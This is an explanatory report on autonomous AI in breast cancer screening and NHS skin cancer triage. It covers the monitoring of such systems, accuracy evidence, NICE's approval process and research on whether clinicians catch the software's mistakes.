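Vara attributes the certification less to the accuracy of its model than to ATMON (short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a second system that monitors the first. From Vara's two announcements, it works as follows:

1. ATMON sets an operating point for each screening site. This is the cut-off on the model's suspicion score below which an examination counts as clearly normal.
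2. It then tracks changes in the mammography machines, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals, along with the site's recall and cancer detection rates.
3. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

Neither announcement gives the limits, or the number of examinations that ATMON needs before it can tell a real change from chance.

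Because the safeguard works on the site as a whole, it protects women screened after the alarm. Women the software wrongly cleared before the alarm would benefit only if the site went back and read their mammograms too.

Vara compares the arrangement to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. A pilot is already in the cockpit when an autopilot disengages, and this safeguard likewise depends on radiologists being available to resume reading. Autonomy is attractive because it frees up their reading time, but a screening site that has reassigned half of its radiologists, or never replaced those who retired, would struggle to read every mammogram again at a day's notice.

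### PRAIM, the study behind the certificate

Vara calls PRAIM, a study in the German national programme, an important part of the evidence for its certification. Eisemann and colleagues, who include Vara's chief technology officer, analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists were responsible for reading each mammogram. For each examination, each radiologist chose whether to use Vara's viewer, and a woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used it.

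The viewer tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" because the model rated them highly unsuspicious. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% rated most suspicious. If the radiologist was about to classify one of these as unsuspicious, the viewer displayed a warning, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers after accepting these warnings.

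The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures are heavily adjusted. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000 for cancers, and 44.5 and 38.4 for recalls. The adjustment was needed because some radiologists preferred to use Vara's viewer for examinations it had tagged as normal and their usual viewer for the others, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

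PRAIM provides less evidence about autonomy, because radiologists remained responsible for the examinations tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated a scenario, which they call "fictitious", in which nobody read those examinations. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group.

Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 45 of them had cancer. These figures include the control group, where the software assigned the tag but nobody saw it. Leaving all 262,055 normal-tagged examinations unread would have spared about 3,000 women a false alarm and missed 45 cancers, or one in about 5,800 examinations. As in AITIC, the gain in detection came from help with the mammograms that people did read.

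The true number of cancers was probably higher than 45. Radiologists found 23 cancers per 100,000 examinations with the tag when neither reader used Vara's viewer (25 of 107,164), compared with 13 per 100,000 when at least one did (20 of 154,891). Seeing the word "normal" may have made radiologists less attentive; their median reading time for these examinations was 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those without a tag or warning. Or they may have opened the viewer for the easier cases. The study's data don't show which explanation is right, and neither count includes cancers that everyone missed.

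PRAIM left interval cancers to a follow-up of two to three years. It used only 2D images, whereas most of the cancers that Transpara cleared in Córdoba were in 3D images. It also could not show how radiologists would behave if the easy mammograms were removed from their worklists and cancer became two or three times as common among the rest. The software's underlying models were updated three times during the study. The Next Web notes that the study tested a different way of using the software from the one now approved.

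### When the images change

How well an operating point works depends on the images used to set it. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* identifies the assumption that those images remain representative of new patients.

That assumption failed in London when Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software at 12 NHS screening sites. The software analysed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The team had set its thresholds using mammograms from 2016. In 2023 the software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team changed the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to the original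 thresholds.

Even a change of model from the same manufacturer can affect how often the software flags women. In the older mammograms that Kelly and colleagues examined, it flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) recommend introducing such software in phases so that each site can adjust the cut-off to its own conditions.

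The London drift was easy to notice because the software flagged too many women. A fall in scores would be harder to notice. The software would clear more examinations, so radiologists would have less to read and fewer women would return for tests, while the additional missed cancers would go unseen.

### How long a rise in missed cancers can stay hidden

Suppose a screening programme has a known interval cancer rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the rate under double reading in MASAI. It then lets software clear some mammograms, and the true rate rises by 20%, to 2.112 per 1,000. How many women must the programme screen before it is likely to detect the increase?

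Write p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its power), the usual approximation is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm risk, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 to the 80% power. Putting in the rates gives

n = [1.96 × 0.0419 + 0.84 × 0.0459]² / 0.000352² ≈ 118,000.

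Among 118,000 women, the programme would expect 208 interval cancers at the old rate and 249 at the new one. It would have to distinguish this difference of 41 from random variation with a standard deviation of about 14. If the programme did not know its old rate precisely and had to measure it over a comparable period, it would need about 245,000 women before the change and the same number after it.

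The average PRAIM site screened around 23,000 women a year, so a site of that size would take about five years to reach 118,000. The programme would then have to wait up to two more years for the last women's interval cancers to appear, or three in Britain, where the gap between screens is longer. Because the cancers accumulate over that time, a large enough rise could be detected sooner, but a rise of 20% probably could not.

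Pooling sites shortens the time needed to collect enough screens, but not the wait for cancers to surface. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, so collecting 118,000 would take about two weeks if all of those screenings used the autonomous mode. Pooling can also hide a fault at one site. If the interval cancer rate doubled at one of 12 equally large sites, the combined rate would rise by only 8%, and detecting that rise would take about 660,000 screens.

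A 20% rise is realistic for this example. The 11 cancers that Transpara cleared in Córdoba amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened, which matches the rise assumed here, though some might not have been found before the next screen. The 45 cancers tagged as normal in PRAIM would raise the rate by at most 5.5%, and a programme would need around 1.5 million screens to detect that.

Software that clears some mammograms may also help radiologists find more cancers in the rest, as it did in both studies. The overall interval cancer rate could then stay level or fall even if women whose mammograms the software cleared did worse than before. A programme can detect this only by counting interval cancers separately among those women.

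### Faster signals

A site can check every evening what share of examinations the software cleared, and a shift like the one in London would show within days. But this share is almost useless for detecting missed cancers, because cancers are so rare. With 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, software that suddenly began clearing every cancer would raise the share by at most 0.63 percentage points. At a site with 500 examinations a week, chance alone moves the share by about two points.

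The recall rate has the same weakness and takes longer to settle. Kelly and colleagues found so much variation from week to week that they warn that drift is hard to detect in a population where cancer is rare. Screening found 73 cancers during their entire deployment, which ran for about two months at each service.

Biopsy results arrive within weeks, but a fall in the cancer detection rate takes more screens to detect than a rise in interval cancers. A loss of 0.35 cancers per 1,000 lowers a detection rate of 6.3 by only 5.6%. By the same formula, detecting that fall takes about 390,000 screens, more than three times as many as with interval cancers, because the same number of missed cancers is measured against a larger and more variable count.

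Radiologists could instead read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, which is the only one of these checks that examines the software's decisions directly. This would reveal gross failures quickly, but small ones only after many readings. At the rate in AITIC, radiologists would have to double-read 1,800 cleared examinations to find one cancer. A site of average PRAIM size that sampled 5% of its cleared examinations would find one roughly every three years. Showing that the rate of misses had doubled would take about 18,000 sampled examinations, almost as many as the software cleared in the whole trial. Sampling would also never reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss.

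Testing each new version of the software on a fixed set of old mammograms with known outcomes would expose a bad update before it reached any patient, because such a set can contain hundreds of cancers. It would not reveal a problem with a new mammography machine, because the set contains none of that machine's images. To detect such problems, a programme also needs to check new images as they are taken. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business, consider it necessary to have automated image quality control and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme leaves examinations unread by humans. At present, a radiologist who sees a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for another.

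Vara says ATMON covers the machines, the daily signals, and the recall and detection rates. In its two announcements of the certification, Vara doesn't mention reading a sample of the cleared mammograms or separately counting interval cancers among women whose mammograms were cleared.

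## Skin cancer referrals discharged by software in the NHS

Some English hospitals let software called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) discharge patients whom a GP has referred with suspected skin cancer. The London company Skin Analytics makes it. More than 650,000 people joined the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023/24, and according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. There are too few specialists to see everyone sooner. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, cites a 2021 report that found 24% of consultant dermatologist posts vacant.

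### From the GP to the letter

When a GP urgently refers a patient with a mole that might be cancer, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London offers an imaging appointment and asks the patient to fill out a medical history questionnaire beforehand, according to the trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology*. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer typically takes the pictures. The patient signs a consent form before the DERM software assesses them. If the patient refuses consent, staff still take the photographs, and a dermatologist assesses them instead.

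Staff photograph the mole with a smartphone fitted with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin, and upload the image. DERM immediately gives the mole one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma, actinic keratosis, atypical naevus or benign. The first three are the main skin cancers, and the next three are early or suspicious changes that also need a dermatologist's attention. If a mole has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most dangerous one. The algorithm does not update itself between versions.

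Staff do not tell the patient the result at the appointment. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with written advice to keep watching the mole and seek help if it changes. When a hospital uses DERM autonomously, no doctor looks at a benign-labelled mole after the GP. If the mole gets any other label, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images remotely and may arrange a biopsy, arrange an urgent or routine clinic visit, or discharge the patient.

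DERM cannot assess every lesion. The white paper's exclusions include lesions that are open, ulcerated or too large for the lens, lesions under hair, tattoos, scars or nails, and lesions on the palms, soles or genitals. About 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible in the company's NHS data, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. Dermatologists assess ineligible lesions in the usual way.

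### How many hospitals have dropped the second read

In mid-2024, dermatologists contracted by Skin Analytics reviewed the lesions that DERM classified as benign, a check called a second read. If they disagreed with a discharge, the case went to a dermatologist at the hospital. Chelsea and Westminster and its sister hospital, West Middlesex, have since stopped using second reads routinely.

There is no public count of how many others have done the same. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts in England use DERM and that all 18 trusts in the South East region will start this autumn. Neither figure separates autonomous services from those with a second read. The figures also can't be added together, because two South East trusts, Buckinghamshire and Ashford and St Peter's, were already using DERM in 2024.

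NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics would like hospitals to make that move soon. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that for every 10,000 referrals, autonomous use saves the equivalent of about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 in second-read costs.

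Those appointments would find some cancers. The University of York researchers who assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that if DERM alone had a sensitivity of 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%. With 600 cancers among 10,000 referrals, that would mean 18 more cancers found, or one for every 50 of the company's 900 appointments. The urgent pathway as a whole finds one cancer for every 17 referrals. The sensitivity and appointment estimates come from different data, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that the second read is a fairly inefficient way to find cancer, though still of some use.

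It is also unclear whether DERM saves money overall. A cost analysis from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research collaboration in south-east England, found higher costs and worse health effects at two sites, including Chelsea and Westminster, but lower costs at two others.

### Objections from dermatologists

The British Association of Dermatologists objected early, with letters in December 2022 and March 2023 about using AI to handle urgent skin cancer referrals. By mid-2024, three trusts had started DERM pilots and then withdrawn. The white paper lists unease over the association's statements among the reasons, along with staff shortages and difficulty collecting outcome data.

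Skin Analytics complained in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that the association had ignored its attempts to get in touch, including an invitation to a webinar on DERM's performance. The company's *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) stressed that 17,454 patients, or 11% of urgent skin referrals, waited more than four weeks for a first assessment in the last quarter of 2022. Long waits are a good reason to look for extra capacity, but they are not evidence of how many cancers DERM misses.

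The clinical experts who advised NICE objected that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two types of pre-cancer, so a patient with an inflammatory skin condition could leave the urgent pathway without a diagnosis. That patient would then join the routine queue, where the average wait was 17 weeks in April 2024. A dermatologist in clinic might have diagnosed the condition and advised on treatment at the first visit. If many patients come back this way, DERM moves work from the urgent queue to the routine one. The experts also valued the chance to examine the rest of the skin for other cancers, though they acknowledged that clinics are currently too busy to do this.

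### How NICE came to recommend it

In its draft guidance, NICE's advisory committee initially called for more research comparing the AI software with and without a health professional's review. The studies were to measure accuracy, referrals for face-to-face appointments and how many lesions the software could assess.

Some of those consulted then appealed through NICE's resolution process. The panel that heard the appeal decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early value assessments, which are meant for promising technologies with incomplete evidence. It cited the committee's own findings that DERM would probably not miss more cancers than dermatologists, that it could roughly halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway, and that hospitals had ways to limit the risk. The recommendation changed because of this procedural ruling, not because a new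 accuracy study had settled the committee's doubts.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), known as HTE24, appeared on 1 May 2025. It allows hospitals to use DERM for three years and pay for it from core NHS funds, on several conditions:

- Skin Analytics must have agreements in place to generate the missing evidence, and must confirm to NICE every year that the work is on track.
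- DERM must have the appropriate regulatory approval. It holds a European Class III certificate, the highest class for a medical device.
- Hospitals must monitor its accuracy regularly.
- A health professional must review the results of people with black or brown skin.

NICE can revise or withdraw the guidance if Skin Analytics does not meet the conditions, and will decide on routine use after the three years. Skin Analytics says that it alone must generate the evidence, so a hospital can use DERM without contributing data, but NHS England recommends that hospitals collect data with the company. In its ten-year health plan, which Skin Analytics quotes, the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval.

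### Accuracy data and who collected them

Most of the data come from Skin Analytics. Its monitoring of NHS services from April 2020 to November 2023 covered 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people, but only 27,747 lesions were assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. Helen Marsden, who works for the company, led DERM-003 and DERM-005, two studies that compared DERM with clinicians. The figures below are as reported by NICE, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

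| Data | DERM's sensitivity | Clinicians' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Clinicians' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring, 27,747 lesions | 97% (melanoma alone: 95%) | | | |
| Thomas et al. (2023), two NHS trusts | 96–100% | | 70.1–73.4% | |
| DERM-003, against face-to-face review | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |
| DERM-005, against remote review of images | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

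DERM-005 included only 67 cancers, 8 of them melanomas, so its sensitivities mean that DERM found 63 cancers and the clinicians found 65. A difference of two cancers could easily be due to chance, but a study this small could also miss a real difference. Neither study tested for equivalence. The committee concluded that it had no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than clinicians, which is a weaker claim than that DERM is as sensitive.

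Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024) reported DERM-005 in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* and concluded that DERM identified significantly more lesions that needed no biopsy or urgent referral than clinicians did. They made this comparison with DERM's sensitivity set at 91% and 92.5%, to match a figure for clinicians from the literature. At the higher sensitivity they also tabulated, DERM's specificity is nearly the same as the clinicians', so most of its advantage depended on a setting that misses more cancers.

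In DERM-003, DERM flagged more than half of the harmless lesions, whereas face-to-face dermatologists flagged fewer than a quarter. For lesions without a biopsy, the study treated a single dermatologist's diagnosis as correct. If that dermatologist mistook a cancer for a harmless lesion, the study would have recorded it as harmless and counted DERM as correct for clearing it.

### What happens to 10,000 referrals

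The example below uses 10,000 urgent referrals, 6% of them with cancer. It applies the company's sensitivity figure of 97% and assumes a specificity of 74%, close to the result in DERM-005.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM flags | 582 | 2,444 | 3,026 |
| DERM clears | 18 | 6,956 | 6,974 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Negative predictive value = 6,956 / 6,974 = 99.7%

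Among 10,000 people, DERM misses 18 cancers, and about one in 387 of the people it clears has cancer. If all 10,000 were discharged unseen, 94% of the discharges would still be correct.

The workload reduction in the example is optimistic. DERM clears about 70% of referrals there, whereas NHS England expects it to discharge around 30%. Two of NICE's figures can explain the gap. The company's economic model assumed a specificity of 42%, based on real-world data, so DERM would clear about 40% of the lesions it assesses. If a quarter of lesions are ineligible, that leaves 30% of the total. At that specificity, DERM would still miss 18 of the 600 cancers in the table, and the negative predictive value would be 99.5%.

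The next table shows how much the negative predictive value rises when the cancer is rarer, with sensitivity still at 97% and specificity at 74%.

| Share with the cancer | Missed per 10,000 | Negative predictive value | If everyone were discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 99.55% | 90% |
| 6% | 18 | 99.74% | 94% |
| 2.5% | 7.5 | 99.90% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 3 | 99.96% | 99% |

A hospital or company can therefore quote a higher figure by counting only one kind of cancer. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with autonomous AI technology* gives DERM "97% effectiveness for detecting skin cancer and 99.96% for ruling out melanoma". The last row shows that a test with 97% sensitivity reaches the second figure for any cancer that affects 1% of patients. Stanciuc reports that the company's own figure for ruling out all skin cancers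 is 99.5%.

### Is 99.8% better than 98.9%?

In the most widely quoted comparison, the NHS England white paper reports a negative predictive value for melanoma of 99.8% for DERM, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists in face-to-face examinations. It concludes that DERM performs at least as well as dermatologists.

DERM's figure comes from 33,693 lesions that ten hospital services assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. Melanomas made up 2.5% of them. DERM labelled 26,944 lesions as something other than melanoma, and 59 of these were melanomas.

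That calculation is partly unfair, because DERM had given 19 of the 59 another suspicious label and a dermatologist would have seen them anyway. Only the other 40 matter for autonomous use, because without a second read these patients would have received a letter saying that their lesion was benign. Seventeen were melanomas in situ, which have not grown beyond the top layer of the skin. Another eight were lentigo maligna, ten were superficial spreading melanomas, one was a nodular melanoma and four were of other kinds. Forty in 33,693 lesions is about 12 per 10,000.

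The figure for dermatologists is based on much less data. Edge Health first pooled 19 face-to-face studies and got 98.0%, but melanoma was more common in those studies, at 8.1% on average. To make the comparison fairer, it kept only the two studies whose share of melanoma (2.7% and 3%) was similar to DERM's. Together, these covered 1,714 lesions and gave 98.9% (98.2–99.5%). This deals with the problem in the previous table but does not make the patients comparable in other respects. The dermatologists and DERM assessed different lesions in different clinics, and the patients may have reached them by different routes.

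The dermatologists' result is also surprisingly poor. At a prevalence of 2.7%, the 1,714 lesions would include about 46 melanomas. If the dermatologists cleared four-fifths of the harmless lesions, a negative predictive value of 98.9% means they missed about 15 of the 46, or a third. Marsden and colleagues took a sensitivity of about 91% for clinicians from the literature. At that sensitivity, dermatologists in the two studies would have missed about four melanomas, and their negative predictive value would have been 99.7%, almost the same as DERM's.

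Either the dermatologists in those two studies did unusually badly, or the studies were better at finding missed melanomas than the NHS records were. Edge Health's data combined clinicians' diagnoses with biopsy results, and hospitals rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless. A melanoma that both DERM and the reviewing dermatologist classified as harmless could therefore have counted as a correct all-clear unless it was diagnosed later. The comparison gives some reassurance that DERM is not much worse than dermatologists at ruling out melanoma, but it is poor evidence that DERM is better.

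### People with black or brown skin

NICE requires the extra review for people with black or brown skin because there is little evidence on how well DERM works for them. No participants in DERM-003 and 1% of those in DERM-005 had black skin. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6, the two darkest of six, but the committee considered the dataset too small.

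Finding no missed cancers is weak evidence of high sensitivity when there were few cancers to find. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. If the same share applied to cancers in the company's data, and 6% of its 27,747 lesions were cancers, this group would have had about eight. Detecting all eight would be consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 69%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Ruling out a sensitivity below 95% would take 59 cancers without a miss.

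To comply with NICE's condition, Skin Analytics' platform can send patients with Fitzpatrick skin types 5 and 6 to a clinician if DERM would otherwise have discharged them. The company says this affects 2–4% of patients. The platform does not do this for type 4, which falls between these types and those NICE describes as white skin (types 1 to 3). NICE's clinical experts would prefer studies to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which estimates total melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale.

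Skin Analytics told the committee that health professionals assess lesions less accurately in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, and that these patients more often end up on routine waiting lists. If that is right, the extra review relies on clinicians in cases where they are less accurate. They can still catch some of DERM's mistakes, provided they do not make the same ones. People from these groups are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM cannot assess and which normally go straight to a dermatologist.

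### How a missed skin cancer comes to light

Without a second read, the patient is the person most likely to notice a mistake. Patients can see a mole, unlike a small breast tumour, and are asked in the discharge letter to watch it. The white paper found 24 lesions that had been assessed by DERM and discharged by a dermatologist, but that patients came back about after an average of 16 months. One was a melanoma, four were squamous cell carcinomas and six were basal cell carcinomas, though some may have become cancerous after the first visit.

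Hospitals have tried to shorten the delay. One hospital moving to autonomous use planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they had any concerns. At another, dermatologists looked through the images of all benign lesions as an internal audit, which is close to keeping the second read. A third said DERM was not fully integrated with its patient records, and wanted the images stored there so doctors could refer to them if a patient returned.

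Skin Analytics' monitoring is much better at detecting false alarms than missed cancers. Flagged lesions often lead to a biopsy, and the company offers a lower price to hospitals that share the results. Cleared lesions aren't normally biopsied, but while a second read was in place, it provided an independent opinion on each one. Once a hospital drops the second read, a missed cancer enters the data only if the patient comes back and someone connects the new diagnosis to the old image. The measured sensitivity could then rise because fewer people are checking.

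Since NICE's decision, no independent comparison of DERM with ordinary care has reported results. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) was published in February 2026, but it is the York assessment that NICE had already used. NHS England has commissioned a new study, described in Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*. It will use existing records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half of them from services with DERM. It will compare autonomous DERM, DERM with remote review by a clinician, remote review alone and direct referral to a specialist. NHS and university researchers will analyse the results independently of Skin Analytics. The study was still being set up in 2026.

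REAL-DERM should be large enough to answer the main question about safety. If 6% of patients have cancer, each half of the study would include about 6,000 cancers. If one half missed 3% of them and the other missed 4%, the totals would be 180 and 240, a gap about three times the typical chance variation. The study is not randomised, however, so differences between the trusts could produce or hide such a gap. Time is also short, because if missed cancers take 16 months to come back, many of those in patients discharged after January 2027 will not appear before NICE's three years end in May 2028. The study will then have to rely on patients the trusts saw earlier.

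Even this study may be too small to show how well DERM works across skin tones. If the national share applies, at most about 30 of 6,000 cancers in DERM services would be in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. Even if DERM found all of them, its true sensitivity in this group could be as low as about 90%.

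## Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

Some hospitals keep a second read behind DERM so that a person can correct its mistakes. A human check can make decisions more accurate, make someone accountable for them, and keep clinicians in practice so that they can take over if the hospital withdraws the software. A check can do one of these without doing the others. Most of the research is about accuracy, and much of it comes from experiments in which radiologists read mammograms with software that is sometimes wrong.

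### Mammograms with deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

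| Experience | Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of work, got only five or six of the 12 misleading cases right. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary tests.

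This early finding doesn't show how often the same thing happens in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. Radiologists will probably grow wary if they notice frequent mistakes, but they have more reason to trust the software after hundreds of right answers in a row. The radiologists also did no readings without a suggestion, so the gap between the last two columns includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

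A later experiment in Milan did include unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane's team asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging the image. When they judged the image first, they switched from a correct judgement to the software's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

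In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to interpret images themselves before opening the software's reading, and calls this the "cheapest available protection". But the team's own figures suggest that the order makes little difference. The order might matter more if radiologists had to write down their first impression, which the team also proposes.

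Both error rates fell by about half when clinicians saw heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the software. But they saw the heatmaps in the last of three readings of the same mammograms, so familiarity with the cases may explain part of the improvement.

### Does experience protect?

In Milan, the least experienced pair of radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw first, and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%. Other studies found a much larger difference between experience levels. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists in Ankara written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an estimated cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases instead of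 77.3%. Senior trainees' results barely changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in brain scans. When software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

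The size of the error may explain some of the disagreement. The wrong estimates in Ankara were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the senior trainees' confidence in them fell sharply. A recommendation off by only one category looks plausible. All these studies are small, but experienced readers seem better at rejecting an obvious mistake than a subtle one.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given a language model's advice with errors planted in half the cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without the planted errors. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

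### When the software marks nothing

For a screening programme, the more serious mistake is a cancer that the software does not mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers catch such cancers, using a commercial product and its real errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

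Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers' gaze settled on these images slightly less often when they had the software, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the large fall in sensitivity, so the readers may also have seen some of the cancers but decided not to recall the women. Among healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

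AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want manufacturers to prioritize avoiding missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false flags. However, a lower threshold for flagging would slow reading. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks on the images and 34 seconds with four or more.

Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that two-thirds of the test cases were cancers and that the readers had little previous experience with AI. The result still fits PRAIM, the German screening study, where radiologists found fewer cancers among mammograms tagged "normal" when they could see the tag.

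*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately on average with AI support. They also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the software has marked the right area but makes them more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

A weakened human check is still useful. The software alone would have found none of the 14 cancers in Taib's study, but readers using it still found about 39% of them. A hospital that removed the reader would lose those detections, but one that relies on the reader as an independent safeguard has little more than half the protection it appears to have.

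### Radiologists who distrust the software

Clinicians sometimes overrule software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either software or another radiologist. When first readings were equally wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from software as if it came from a radiologist. Telling second readers who or what had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

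Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms. Second readers improved cancer detection less when the first reader was software than when it was a human. Human first readers found 84.3% of cancers on average, and adding a second reader raised this to 90.7%. The software alone found 83.6%, and adding a second reader raised this only to 85.2%. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the software had marked correctly.

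Radiologists showed the same reluctance in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which took place during real screening in Stockholm. They recalled 4.6% of women whom only the software had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, according to the trade site DOTmed. Some of that caution is probably sound, since software raises many false alarms. But a human check can also remove correct findings, and a hospital that measures only how often clinicians overrule the software will not know how often that happens.

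### Why rare mistakes are hard to catch

People are poor at watching for rare events. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search quoted in *Diagnostic Imaging* (2025), says that misses become more common as the disease becomes rarer. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive to rare events for more than half an hour.

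As the software improves, radiologists get less practice at recognising the cancers it misses. In the Córdoba trial, radiologists found one missed cancer for about every 1,800 mammograms that the software had cleared. At that rate, a radiologist who reviewed 5,000 such mammograms a year would come across fewer than three of these cancers. Radiologists also get hardly any feedback, because a cancer that they overlook too surfaces late, and perhaps at another clinic.

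Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the problem to her work in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They propose designing software that gives overseers reasons to stop and think, and rotating people before their attention fades.

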